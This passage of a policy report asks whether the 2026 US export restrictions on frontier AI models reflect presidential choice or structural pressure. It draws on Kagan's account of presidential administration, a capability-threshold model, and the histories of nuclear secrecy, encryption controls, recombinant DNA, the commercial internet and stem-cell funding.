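Congress usually gives regulatory powers to agency heads rather than to the president, so the leadership explanation also requires that presidents can steer agencies. In *Presidential Administration*, Kagan (2001) argued that presidents had become much better at this. She had worked on domestic policy in Bill Clinton's White House and now sits on the Supreme Court.

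In his first month in office, Ronald Reagan ordered the White House budget office to review all major regulations from executive agencies. Under him and George H. W. Bush, the reviews tended to weaken or delay new rules, and some scholars concluded that presidential supervision was inherently deregulatory. Clinton kept the reviews, but his budget office was friendlier to regulation. He also regularly sent agency heads formal directives and announced their work to the public as his own, which earlier presidents had done only occasionally. Pierce (2026) calls this approach "highly personal and overtly political". Clinton used it to pursue his policies on health care, welfare, tobacco and guns while a hostile Congress blocked legislation.

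Kagan's history is good evidence for the leadership explanation, because a new president inherited much the same means of controlling agencies and used them for the opposite purpose. But she attributes the growth of presidential control mainly to divided government, which leads any president to act through the agencies because Congress won't cooperate. On her account, circumstances explain why presidents of both parties rely on these methods, while the party in power affects whether they regulate more or less.

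Lawyers disagree about whether a president can dictate a decision that Congress has assigned to an agency head. The conventional view was that the president could not, but Kagan argued that courts should usually read such laws as letting the president do so, except for independent agencies, whose heads the president cannot dismiss at will. The dispute hardly matters for export controls, because the Act gives the basic authority to the president.

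She thought presidents had limited control, because no White House has time to supervise all regulation, and Congress, experts and interest groups compete for influence. A president's personal views should therefore matter most on the few subjects that get sustained White House attention, and in 2026 frontier AI was one of them.

Kagan also defended the system, arguing that it makes government more effective and lets voters see who is responsible. The second argument is strongest when presidents claim decisions publicly, as Clinton did, and much weaker for the June ban, which the government did not publish. After Trump's first term, Legal Planet's *Rethinking Presidential Administration* (2021) concluded that Kagan had been right about the benefits but wrong about the risks. It argued that only the agency has an institutional commitment to the law it administers, while senior White House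 staff care about the president's agenda.

Other critics focused on the courts. Kagan had proposed that judges defer more to an agency's decision when the president had been closely involved in it. *Presidential Maladministration* warned that some kinds of influence from the top are a problem. Kovacs (2021), in *From Presidential Administration to Bureaucratic Dictatorship*, complained that Kagan's article barely connected with the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress has exempted export controls from most of that Act's protections, so a president who wants to use export controls against one company faces fewer obstacles than Clinton did when he wanted a new rule on tobacco.

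### Evidence from leaders who died in office

A few presidents are too small a sample to show how much leaders matter in general. Jones and Olken studied far more cases and had a way around the main problem in comparing leaders, which is that economic growth affects who stays in power. American presidents, for instance, are more likely to win re-election during a boom. A simple comparison of growth under successive leaders would therefore confuse cause and effect.

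Natural or accidental deaths in office avoid that problem. Jones and Olken therefore excluded assassinations, which may be a response to conditions in the country. Their data covered 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 77 died from natural causes or accidents, and they could use 57 of those deaths.

For each death, they compared average growth over the five years before with average growth over the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. A good leader's death should lower growth and a bad leader's should raise it, so they tested whether the changes were larger, up or down, than normal fluctuations in those countries would produce. They expected no consistent direction, and the average change was close to zero. Their statistic J compares the variance of the changes with the variance expected if leaders made no difference. A value of 1 means no effect,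 and they got 1.312.

To convert J into an effect on growth, they used

θ² = (J − 1) × σ² / (T × (1 − ρ))

Here θ is the change in annual growth from a leader who is one standard deviation better, σ is the normal fluctuation in growth (6 percentage points), T is the five-year window, and ρ is the correlation between one leader's quality and the next's. If the quality of successive leaders is unrelated, ρ is 0 and θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year, which is a very large effect. As a check, they moved the dates of the deaths back by five or six years, to times when no leader had died, and found nothing unusual.

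The effect came from autocracies. For 29 autocrats, J was 1.621, which implies an effect of 2.1 percentage points a year. For 22 democratic leaders, J was 1.000, which means no detectable effect. Among the autocrats, the effect was strongest in countries without political parties and was not detectable in countries with parties.

If successors closely resemble the leaders they replace, ρ is near 1, and the test will find little effect however powerful the office is. The test is therefore limited evidence that American presidents hardly matter, because when one dies, the vice-president takes over, usually from the same party and with many of the same officials. Harris and Trump differ much more than a president and vice-president usually do.

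Growth is also only an indirect guide to AI restrictions, because it depends on the decisions of millions of people, while the June ban needed only one decision. Jones and Olken acknowledged that a leader could change many policies without changing the growth rate. When they looked at policies directly, they found clear changes in inflation after autocrats died, but no persuasive evidence of changes in fiscal, trade or security policy. They measured security policy by armed conflict, which is rare and has little in common with a licensing decision.

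Even if leaders matter in general, it is hard to show that a particular leader did. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant. They point out that one can infer little about any particular leader from Jones and Olken's result.

Explaining the restrictions of 2026 by Trump's character has the same problem, because there is only one president to study. After the fact, almost any decision can look typical of the person who made it. Supporters of the leadership explanation would do better to say in advance what they expect to change when officials leave. Their case gets stronger if the restrictions loosen after the officials behind them leave, even though the models keep improving, and weaker if the replacements continue the same policy.

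### A threshold model

Suppose two administrations differ only in how capable an AI system must be before they restrict it. The following model, which is this report's own, illustrates how much that difference would matter.

Frontier capability starts at C and rises by g points a year, so after t years it has reached C + g × t. Administration A acts when capability reaches its action threshold, D_A. Administration B is more tolerant and waits for D_B. A acts after (D_A − C)/g years and B after (D_B − C)/g years. Subtracting one from the other removes the starting level:

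delay = (D_B − D_A) / g

The research group Epoch AI provides a figure for g through its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The best non-reasoning models had improved by only 6 points a year.

| Gap between thresholds | Delay at 14 points a year | Delay at 6 points a year |
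|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 6 months | 1 year 2 months |
| 14 points | 1 year | 2 years 4 months |
| 28 points | 2 years | 4 years 8 months |
| 56 points | 4 years | 9 years 4 months |

At the recent pace, a 7-point disagreement between two administrations would delay a restriction by six months, and a 56-point disagreement would delay it by a full presidential term. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 when it came out in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5, one of the two models in the June ban, scored 162. For a four-year delay, the administrations would have to disagree by more than the 36 points of progress between those models.

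Fast progress therefore shrinks differences in timing. Suppose one administration would act at a score 24 points higher than another. If scores rise 6 points a year, it would act four years later, which is long enough to leave the decision to the next president. If they rise 14 points a year, it would act less than two years later. The smallest gaps may be impossible to observe. At the faster rate, two administrations acting six months apart differ by 7 points, which is about the width of Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5 (159 to 166).

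This supports the weak claim only if every plausible president has a threshold that models will soon reach. Faster progress would make no difference under a president who would never restrict a model, whatever it could do.

The model supports the strong claim much less, because it predicts only a date. On that date, one president might ask Congress to license every developer, while another might have the Secretary of Commerce write to one company. The growth rate does not determine the form of a restriction, its targets or the procedure behind it. Fast progress might even increase the differences between presidents, since a president with little time has to rely on the powers and advisers already at hand.

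### Where the model fails

Danger is not a single number. Officials worry about particular abilities, such as hacking, and a general index tracks these only roughly. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) split the benchmark results into four kinds of ability. Models had already passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, although the post cautions that this may reflect broad recall more than an ability to do science. On agentic tasks, where a model carries out a series of steps by itself, they were reaching the level of a skilled generalist only around the summer of 2026. They still trailed human experts in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A president who mainly fears biological weapons could therefore act at a very different time from one who mainly fears autonomous hacking, even if both are equally cautious. Epoch itself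 used four separate measures when it studied whether progress had sped up, in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*

The model also assumes that everyone agrees on how capable the AI systems are. In June, according to Just Security, Anthropic considered the weaknesses exposed by a set of jailbreaks minor, while the government thought they justified a ban. Thresholds can also change, since a serious cyberattack could make a tolerant president cautious overnight even if the AI systems stayed the same.

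Some restrictions have motives unrelated to capability. The supply chain designation grew out of a contract dispute. Even for the June ban, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

The model also can't explain why a government would lift a restriction. In the model, capability only rises, so once it passes a government's threshold for a restriction, the restriction stays. But Commerce lifted the June ban after a review and cooperation from Anthropic, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Perhaps better safeguards had made the AI models less dangerous without making them less capable, in which case another president might have lifted the ban too. Or perhaps Anthropic's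 cooperation mattered mainly because it repaired relations with these particular officials.

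## What happened with nuclear energy and encryption?

We can't tell how much the president matters from one presidency, so this section looks at nuclear energy and encryption, where the cases run from Franklin Roosevelt to Trump. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of them about arms races and treaties. The domestic history is more like the events of 2026, because it concerns who inside the United States may own, sell or publish something dangerous.

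### Nuclear energy began in government hands

Physicists discovered fission in 1938 and wrote about it openly, but the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime programme, built the first bomb. When the war ended, there was no private nuclear company to restrict. Congress had to decide how much of the government's monopoly to give up, whereas with AI the government has to decide how much to restrict technology that private companies already have.

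The War Department drafted the first proposal, the May-Johnson bill, which would have let a new commission write its own rules on nuclear secrets. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, a government nuclear plant in Tennessee, many Manhattan Project scientists opposed the bill because it kept research under military control. Truman withdrew his support, and in December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill. McMahon presented the choice as one between civilian and military control, which was a little unfair because the May-Johnson bill also provided for civilian control.

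The historian Alex Wellerstein (2022) recounts in *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?* that McMahon's first draft of the bill contained almost no secrecy. It would have treated the bomb like a tank, in that everybody may know what a tank is and only the details of a particular model are secret. But in early 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, leaked news of a minor Soviet spy ring in Canada to the press. The committee then rewrote the bill, changing a section on the "dissemination" of information into one on its "control". Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946, after what Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls a "sometimes bitter debate".

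The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* went much further than anything the U.S. government has tried with AI. It gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. It abolished patents on inventions useful only for nuclear weapons. The Commission could license companies for a civilian use only after reporting on that use to Congress and then waiting 90 days while Congress was in session.

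The secrecy rule covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as the production of fissionable material and its use for power. People came to call such information "born secret", because the rule applies as soon as anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. The Commission could release information from the category but could not add to it. Wellerstein explains that Congress made the category as wide as possible at the start so that officials could never widen it themselves.

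Both bills set up a commission to run the field, so some form of federal control was never in doubt. The secrecy rule was much less certain, because it entered the winning bill only after a general talked to reporters. Without that leak, Truman might well have signed a more open law. The arrest of the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs in 1950 would then probably have pushed Congress toward secrecy anyway, but four years later and after journals had published much more physics.

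### What later presidents changed

The 1946 Act let the president decide who physically held the bombs. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the civilian Commission kept nearly the whole stockpile under Truman because of fears that the military would use the weapons too soon. From Eisenhower on, the military held almost all of them. Congress had not substantially changed that part of the law, so the change came from the White House, although the arsenal and the Soviet threat had also grown.

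Eisenhower also changed civilian nuclear policy. He wanted American industry to develop nuclear power and thought the country could share some materials and know-how with friendly nations, as *Atomic Energy Acts* describes. The law he signed on 30 August 1954 let private firms own and run reactors under licence. The government kept ownership of the fuel for another decade, until Congress ended that arrangement under Lyndon Johnson.

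Britain and the Soviet Union were both building nuclear power stations, so any president had a reason to want American ones. A Democratic president, though, might have chosen to have a federal agency own them instead of utilities. In 1956 the Senate passed a bill by two Democrats, Albert Gore Sr. and Chet Holifield, directing the Atomic Energy Commission to build large power reactors itself, but the House rejected it.

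Presidents also disagreed about reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. The plutonium can be used in new fuel or in a bomb. Gerald Ford put commercial reprocessing on hold in 1976, Jimmy Carter deferred it indefinitely in 1977, and Ronald Reagan lifted the ban in 1981. Reagan's decision did little to revive the industry, because by then companies no longer thought the plants would be profitable.

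### A magazine and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, was preparing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had no security clearance. He pieced the design together from published material and from interviews at weapons plants. The editors sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials offered to help rewrite the secret passages. The magazine declined, and the government went to court to stop publication, with President Carter's personal approval.

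In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement from Morland's article. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid some unproductive approaches, and he noted that only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American one. His main argument was that a mistake in silencing the magazine could be corrected later, whereas a mistake in the other direction "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He issued the injunction, which was the first of its kind in US history as far as he knew.

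The government had failed in 1971 to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought the most important difference between that case and his was that Congress had passed a specific law about nuclear secrets, but he added that he would have been justified in issuing the injunction without it.

The injunction lasted six months, during which a researcher found reports on bomb design on an open shelf in the Los Alamos library. On 16 September a small Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from a computer programmer who had worked out his own design as a hobby. The Justice Department dropped the case the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. Wellerstein thinks the appeal judges were leaning towards finding the "born secret" rule possibly unconstitutional, so the government had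 reason to welcome an excuse to drop the case. By suing, it had also publicly confirmed that Morland was broadly right.

Other presidents would probably have sued too. In 1950, under Truman, the Commission persuaded *Scientific American* to burn 3,000 copies of an issue with an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe gave evidence for the government in 1979. *The Washington Post* remarked that Richard Nixon's administration had never been lucky enough to have such a good case against the press.

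A president can't easily abolish nuclear secrecy. Most classification rests on executive orders, so a president can arguably declassify what he likes. But Wellerstein points out that Congress wrote the procedure for releasing nuclear secrets into the statute and put the Energy Department in charge of it. The president's only explicit role in declassifying them is to settle disagreements between that department and the Pentagon. Nuclear secrecy therefore depends much less on who is president than the AI restrictions of 2026 do, since those rest on an executive order and letters.

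### Encryption before the Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the Cold War, governments had nearly all the good codes. In 1976 two researchers at Stanford, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. British government mathematicians had found similar methods a few years earlier but kept them secret.

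The following year an NSA employee warned an engineering society that publishing such research might break the arms export rules. The agency considered seeking a nuclear-style secrecy law for research on codes, but concluded that it had no chance in Congress. It then asked researchers to submit their papers voluntarily before publication, but this arrangement broke down after about a decade.

The government had more success with exports. The State Department kept encryption on the Munitions List, along with missiles and tanks, so a company needed an arms licence to sell strong encryption abroad. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States. In 1992, under George H. W. Bush, officials agreed to approve exports quickly if the software used keys of no more than 40 bits. There are about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible 40-bit keys, which was too many for a thief with a home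 computer to try in 1992 but far too few to stop the NSA.

### A chip that two presidents wanted

AT&T alarmed the police by preparing to sell the TSD-3600, a device that encrypted ordinary phone calls. Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023) describes its price as within reach of "the average mafioso". A government memo from February 1993, posted by the privacy group EPIC (1993), put the price at about half that of similar devices. According to the memo, Bush's attorney general, William Barr, had recused himself in November 1992 and left the matter to the FBI director, who thought a version with the government's own Clipper chip would suit the police very well. AT&T was to make 9,000 phones for the government.

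Bill Clinton took office in January 1993 and announced the Clipper chip in April. The White House (1993) denied that the chip gave the government any new authority to listen to calls. That was true in a narrow sense, because the chip was meant to preserve the police's existing ability to wiretap.

Each Clipper chip contained its own secret key. Under an arrangement called key escrow, the government kept a copy in two halves, one at the agency that sets technical standards and the other at the Treasury. When a call began, the two phones agreed on a temporary key, and the chip sent a scrambled copy of it that only the chip's own key could unlock. Police with legal authority for a wiretap would obtain and combine the two halves, recover the temporary key and listen to the call.

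Buying the Clipper chip was voluntary, but the government would buy only Clipper phones for itself, and these could not hold encrypted calls with other makes, according to MIT CSAIL's *Clipper*. Officials hoped that their own orders would create a standard that everyone else would follow. Tillipman described the same method for AI, a voluntary scheme backed by purchasing power, but it didn't work for Clipper. Customers did not want a phone to which the government held a key, and outsiders couldn't check its security because the design was classified.

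In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the chip checked the scrambled copy with a code of only 16 bits. That allowed 65,536 possible values, so a computer could use trial and error to find a fake copy that the other phone would accept. The caller would then have strong encryption, with no way for the police to decrypt the call. The proposal was dead by 1996, according to EFF.

Clipper is probably the best evidence in either history for the structural explanation. The idea was a response to a cheap phone rather than to an election, and it passed from a Republican administration to a Democratic one within weeks. Glennon's theory of permanent security officials fits well here, since Clinton adopted the FBI's plan even though he had courted Silicon Valley in his campaign.

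### Why the export controls failed

The controls were weak because anyone could copy encryption software. In 1991 a programmer named Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. He was worried about a bill, sponsored by Senator Joe Biden, that called on communications companies to ensure government access to messages. Someone posted PGP on the internet, and it soon spread around the world. Federal prosecutors spent three years investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, then dropped the case in 1996. Meanwhile MIT Press had printed the entire program as a book. Books were exempt from the controls, so people abroad could buy it, scan the pages and run the code.

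The exemption for books led the government to make some strange decisions. In 1994 an engineer, Philip Karn, asked the State Department whether he could export a textbook with encryption programs printed in the back. Officials told him he could export the book but not a floppy disk containing the same programs.

The courts also took up the difference between a book and a disk. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the idea. The State Department told him he needed an arms licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that programmers communicate with each other in source code, so requiring a licence before publication was a prior restraint on speech, like the order against *The Progressive*. A federal judge agreed in 1996, and so did an appeals panel in 1999, by two votes to one.

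The government replied that it was controlling what the software did, not what it expressed. Clinton put that argument into an executive order in November 1996, when he moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's more ordinary export rules. The order gave the Justice Department a role in reviewing licences. Companies could now export 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possible values as 40-bit ones, if they promised to develop systems that gave the police access.

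Few people wanted those systems either, and the commercial case against the controls was getting stronger. American companies had to make a separate version of their software with weak encryption for foreign customers, or sell the weak version to everyone. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days using idle time on other people's computers, and in 1998 campaigners built a machine for under $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in less than three days. Foreign customers could read about this in the newspapers. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, and more than half the House of Representatives had signed on to a bill to loosen the controls.

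In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export ordinary commercial encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. People who published source code mostly just had to notify the government. The appeals court had meanwhile withdrawn the Bernstein ruling to rehear the case with more judges, but the rules changed and it never did. Another federal judge had ruled against Karn. So at the end of the 1990s, the idea that code is speech had good support but no final decision from the Supreme Court.

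Copying and lost sales look more important than the lawsuits. The government could have kept fighting Bernstein for years, but it could not recall PGP or stop foreign companies from selling what American companies couldn't. The controls still had an effect for a decade or so, because much of the world's software shipped with weak keys. Some of that weakness outlived the rules, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys.

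Clinton presided over both the push to control encryption and the retreat from it. A change of president therefore can't explain the retreat, and neither can a structural explanation in which states only ever want more control. The security agencies' interests had hardly changed, but the economic interests opposed to control had grown with the internet, and they prevailed. George W. Bush kept the looser rules even after the attacks of September 2001, when one senator called for compulsory government access and dropped the idea within weeks.

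### The five questions

| Question | Nuclear energy | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Did the government restrict it? | Yes, under every president since Truman | Exports only. Americans stayed free to use it at home |
| When did it start? | The monopoly came with the war, the secrecy rule after a spy scare | Clipper followed a cheap phone and survived a change of president |
| With what instrument? | Statutes, which presidents could not rewrite | Export rules, executive orders and government purchasing |
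| Against whom? | Everyone, including a magazine that used public sources | Exporters, and phone makers who wanted federal orders |
| By what procedure? | A civilian commission, with custody and private ownership changing under Eisenhower | State until 1996, then Commerce, with the switch made under one president |

The histories of nuclear energy and encryption both support the weak claim, though encryption does so only for exports. They give less support to the strong claim. Presidents had several real disagreements on nuclear policy, over who should hold the bombs and whether to allow reprocessing. For encryption, the instrument and the procedure changed a great deal, but mostly within Clinton's eight years. Neither history includes a case of a president singling out one company over a political quarrel.

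The legal basis of the controls seems to have affected how long they lasted. Congress wrote the nuclear rules into law, and most of them are still in force. Presidents and agencies wrote the encryption rules, so one administration could dismantle them without a vote in Congress. Encryption was also far harder to control, which may explain part of the difference. But the AI restrictions of 2026 have the same kind of legal basis as the encryption rules.

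### Did the government lose the fight but win the principle?

Grogan calls encryption the closest precedent for AI because he thinks the government lost the fight but made its right of access "non-negotiable". He also says the government subjected encryption to "mandatory key escrow demands", but Clipper, its key escrow scheme, was voluntary. In 1997 the FBI director asked Congress to make access compulsory, and a House committee approved a bill that would have done so, but it never became law.

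It is hard to find where the government established Grogan's principle for encryption. A 1994 law, passed during the fight over Clipper, required telephone companies to build their networks so that police could tap them, but it excused a company from decrypting a customer's messages unless the company had supplied the encryption and held the key. Congress therefore accepted the principle for telephone lines but declined to extend it to encryption.

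Officials under both Obama and Trump kept asking for access to encrypted data, but Congress passed no law requiring companies to provide it. EFF notes that the Obama administration signalled in 2010 that it wanted legislation. In 2015 the administration decided not to seek any, and a few months later the Justice Department got a court order telling Apple to help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. The department dropped the case after someone sold the FBI another way into the phone. Trump, then a candidate, had called for a boycott of Apple. In 2019 his attorney general, William Barr, who had held the post before, demanded that technology companies provide access to encrypted messages.

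Other officials have supported encryption. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers broke into American phone networks, US cybersecurity officials advised people to use encrypted messaging. In 2025, Trump's intelligence director welcomed Britain's promise to drop a demand for access to Apple users' data. The government would be unlikely to recommend products that block its access if it considered that access non-negotiable.

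Grogan does not count the government's losses in the market and in Congress as evidence against his prediction. He might accept that he was wrong if the government had never asked for access, but hardly anyone expected that, so his prediction was very unlikely to fail. A more testable prediction would be that a state that demands access to a technology will get a legal right to it within, say, ten years. By that standard, Grogan is wrong about encryption, since officials have been asking for access for more than thirty years.

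He could better defend his view by arguing that states find ways around encryption without permission. The FBI bought one, and EFF says that from 2000 on the NSA secretly tried to put weaknesses into encryption standards. This shows that the government still wanted information after its defeat. But these methods gave it no authority over the companies, which remained free to sell encryption it could not read.

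Grogan also compares key escrow to open-weight AI models, which he calls the same demand "by other means". The comparison doesn't work very well, because escrow would have let the police read other people's messages, whereas a government that holds a model's weights doesn't learn what other people do with them.

### Is AI more like uranium or more like code?

Hatz reports that critics of the nuclear analogy stress how much AI research happens outside government. In this respect AI resembles encryption. Public money paid for much of the early research, as Grogan says, but companies built the frontier models and already had paying customers when the government stepped in. Restrictions that come this late take something away from people who can lobby and sue, whereas Congress faced no such customers when it acted on nuclear energy in 1946.

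Frontier AI falls between nuclear weapons and encryption in how easily people can copy and use it. Morland's article explained the idea of a bomb, but a reader would still have needed what Warren called "a large, sophisticated industrial capability" to build one. Zimmermann's program, PGP, was a finished product that ran on a home computer. The weights of a frontier model are also a finished product, and anyone who gets the file can copy it, but running the model takes expensive hardware. Once someone publishes the weights, the situation is close to that of PGP in 1991.

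Encryption needed no special materials that inspectors could count. Hatz describes several proposals to treat advanced chips as the AI equivalent of fissile material, because a government can track them through the supply chain. Controlling chips is much less effective than controlling plutonium, because chips have many ordinary uses and limits on new ones don't affect a model that somebody has already trained. Still, chip controls give officials a way to slow rivals down, which they never had with encryption.

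American AI companies face foreign competition, much as American encryption companies did in the 1990s. By early 2026, according to Grogan, most of the leading open-weight reasoning models came from Chinese institutions, and anyone could download them. A foreign customer who loses access to an American model can switch to one of these, as encryption buyers turned to the 805 foreign products. The larger the American models' advantage, the worse these substitutes are and the more a ban hurts foreign customers. If the advantage is small, the ban mainly reduces the American company's sales.

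AI companies may get less help from the courts than Bernstein did. His case rested mainly on the fact that programmers read source code. Nobody reads billions of model weights, so the government's old argument that it controls what software does, regardless of what it expresses, would be stronger. The June ban had even less to do with publishing, because it cut off foreign users of a service that ran on the company's own machines. A researcher who wanted to publish weights together with the code and a paper would have a better claim, because the case would be much closer to Bernstein's.

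## Which technologies escaped control or were treated differently by each president?

Nuclear energy and encryption fit the view that governments will control powerful technologies, because the US government tried to control both. A fair test of that view also needs technologies that the government mostly left alone, and others where policy changed with the president.

A president can change a policy's aim (what the government wants to achieve), its severity (how much it forbids) or only its form (such as which office decides). A change of aim is the best evidence for the leadership explanation, because a change of form can leave everyone doing much the same as before.

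### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to insert DNA from one organism into another. Some of them worried that they might accidentally turn a harmless bacterium into a dangerous one, and in 1973 a group voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risk. The Academy's panel asked scientists to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and recommended matching the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment.

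The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned this advice into guidelines in June 1976, under Gerald Ford. Researchers had to use weakened strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory, and the riskiest work required special facilities. NIH could enforce the guidelines only on researchers it funded, but other federal agencies adopted them too, and most companies chose to comply, according to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982).

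Many people thought this was too weak. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, warned that something "could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein", according to Time's *Doomsday*. Harvard and MIT paused some of their experiments while eight citizens studied the question. The city council then let the work resume under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's.

Most observers expected Congress to go further. Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near consensus that "some form of federal legislation ultimately will control recombinant DNA research". Time wrote of "impending federal legislation" that would cover company laboratories too. The White House, NIH and most scientists agreed that the guidelines should bind everyone.

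In 1977 and 1978 Congress considered bills that ranged from a complete moratorium to licences for laboratories. Four committees held hearings, and two major bills passed full committee, but neither reached the floor of the House or Senate. People who agreed on the safety rules still argued about administrative details and about whether a federal law should override stricter local ones. In 1980 a senator proposed only that private laboratories notify the government of their work, and Congress did not act on that either.

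This episode is a serious problem for the structural explanation. The 1977 forecast looked very safe because the public was frightened and the president, the responsible agency and the relevant committees wanted roughly the same thing. Yet almost fifty years later, the United States still had no overarching law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

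Meanwhile NIH loosened its guidelines. It revised them in 1978 because they had proved unnecessarily strict. In January 1980 it relaxed the precautions for many experiments with a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80 per cent of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted work with that strain. Two scientists proposed making all the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions that received NIH funding.

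The rules became less severe under both Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan, though their aim stayed the same. Johnson attributed the revisions to a growing belief that scientists had exaggerated the risks. This fits one part of the structural explanation rather well, since the rules loosened as the estimated danger fell and the change of president made little visible difference. But it contradicts Higgs's ratchet, because the fear of 1977 produced hardly any lasting federal power.

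The DNA guidelines have lasted half a century without a statute. They may have survived because they were easy to adjust and few people thought them worth fighting, whereas nuclear secrecy probably survived because Congress made it hard to remove. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy covering all biohazards, including work it doesn't fund at institutions that take its money (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

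A defender of the structural explanation could point to the government's regulation of genetically engineered products, but agencies regulate these mostly as ordinary medicines, crops and pesticides, under a division of labour that the Reagan White House set out in 1986.

### The commercial internet

The US government funded and used the early internet, then largely gave up control of it. The internet grew out of Arpanet, which the Pentagon's research agency started in 1969. In 1983 the military moved its own traffic to a separate network, and by 1995 private companies were running the main American links.

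In 1996 Congress acted to protect the new internet industry. The year before, a New York court had ruled that Prodigy, an online service that removed some offensive posts, was legally responsible for the ones it left up. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act reversed that rule, so a website is generally not treated as the publisher of what its users post. A Republican and a Democrat wrote the provision, and the House approved it 420 to 4.

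The same Act did ban sending indecent material to children online. Bill Clinton signed the Act, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban in June 1997. A few days later Clinton published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which set out his administration's policy that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online trade.

Clinton was still fighting for limits on encryption at the time, and the framework itself promoted encryption that the police could unlock. Because the same administration took opposite approaches to two closely related technologies, Clinton's personality can't explain the difference. It was probably due to the agencies' interests. Strong encryption threatened to end wiretaps that the FBI and the NSA relied on, but no security agency had much to lose from online shopping.

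A different president would probably have left the internet alone too, given that vote in the House. George W. Bush kept the same general approach. In 2020 both Trump and Biden called for the repeal of Section 230, but when Biden left office in 2025 it had not been repealed and the basic rule had hardly changed.

Congress eventually imposed restrictions. In 2018 it removed some of the protection to fight sex trafficking, and in 2024 it passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. But a prediction of control that could take 28 years to come true, as with the TikTok law, doesn't help anyone who wants to know what will happen during the next two presidencies.

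### Embryonic stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body. Scientists first isolated human ones in 1998. Isolating them destroys the embryo, which is usually left over from fertility treatment. The dispute was about whether taxpayers should fund this research. Nobody argued that the cells would give the state or its rivals more power, so the structural explanation makes no prediction here. The case shows how much presidents can change policy when security agencies have no stake.

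Since the 1996 budget year, Congress has attached the Dickey amendment to its annual spending laws. It bars federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Clinton administration lawyers decided that the government could still pay for work on cells that others had extracted from embryos. NIH issued guidelines for that work in 2000 but had not funded any of it by the time Clinton left office.

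In August 2001 George W. Bush allowed federal money for research on stem cell lines, populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory, if the lines already existed. Only 21 lines qualified, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*. Congress twice passed bills to allow more, and Bush vetoed both. In March 2009 Barack Obama removed the cut-off date, and by January 2013 researchers could use 200 lines with federal money.

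In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order Removing Barriers to Responsible Scientific Research* (2009), Obama promised to "lift the ban on Federal funding" for embryonic stem cell research. The word "ban" was a little unfair to Bush, who was the first president to provide any federal funding for it, but Obama's policy did differ from Bush's in both aim and severity. Bush wanted to support the science without encouraging people to destroy more embryos. Obama thought the government had forced "a false choice between sound science and moral values", as quoted in PBS News Hour's *Obama Lifts Restrictions on Stem Cell Funding* (2009).

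Nye's method of replacing each president with his most plausible rival gives different results for Bush's limit and for its removal. Al Gore, who lost to Bush in 2000, would presumably have kept Clinton's guidelines, so the limit looks like a result of that very close election. But John McCain, who lost to Obama in 2008, had voted for both bills that Bush vetoed, so the limit might well have been lifted whoever won in 2008.

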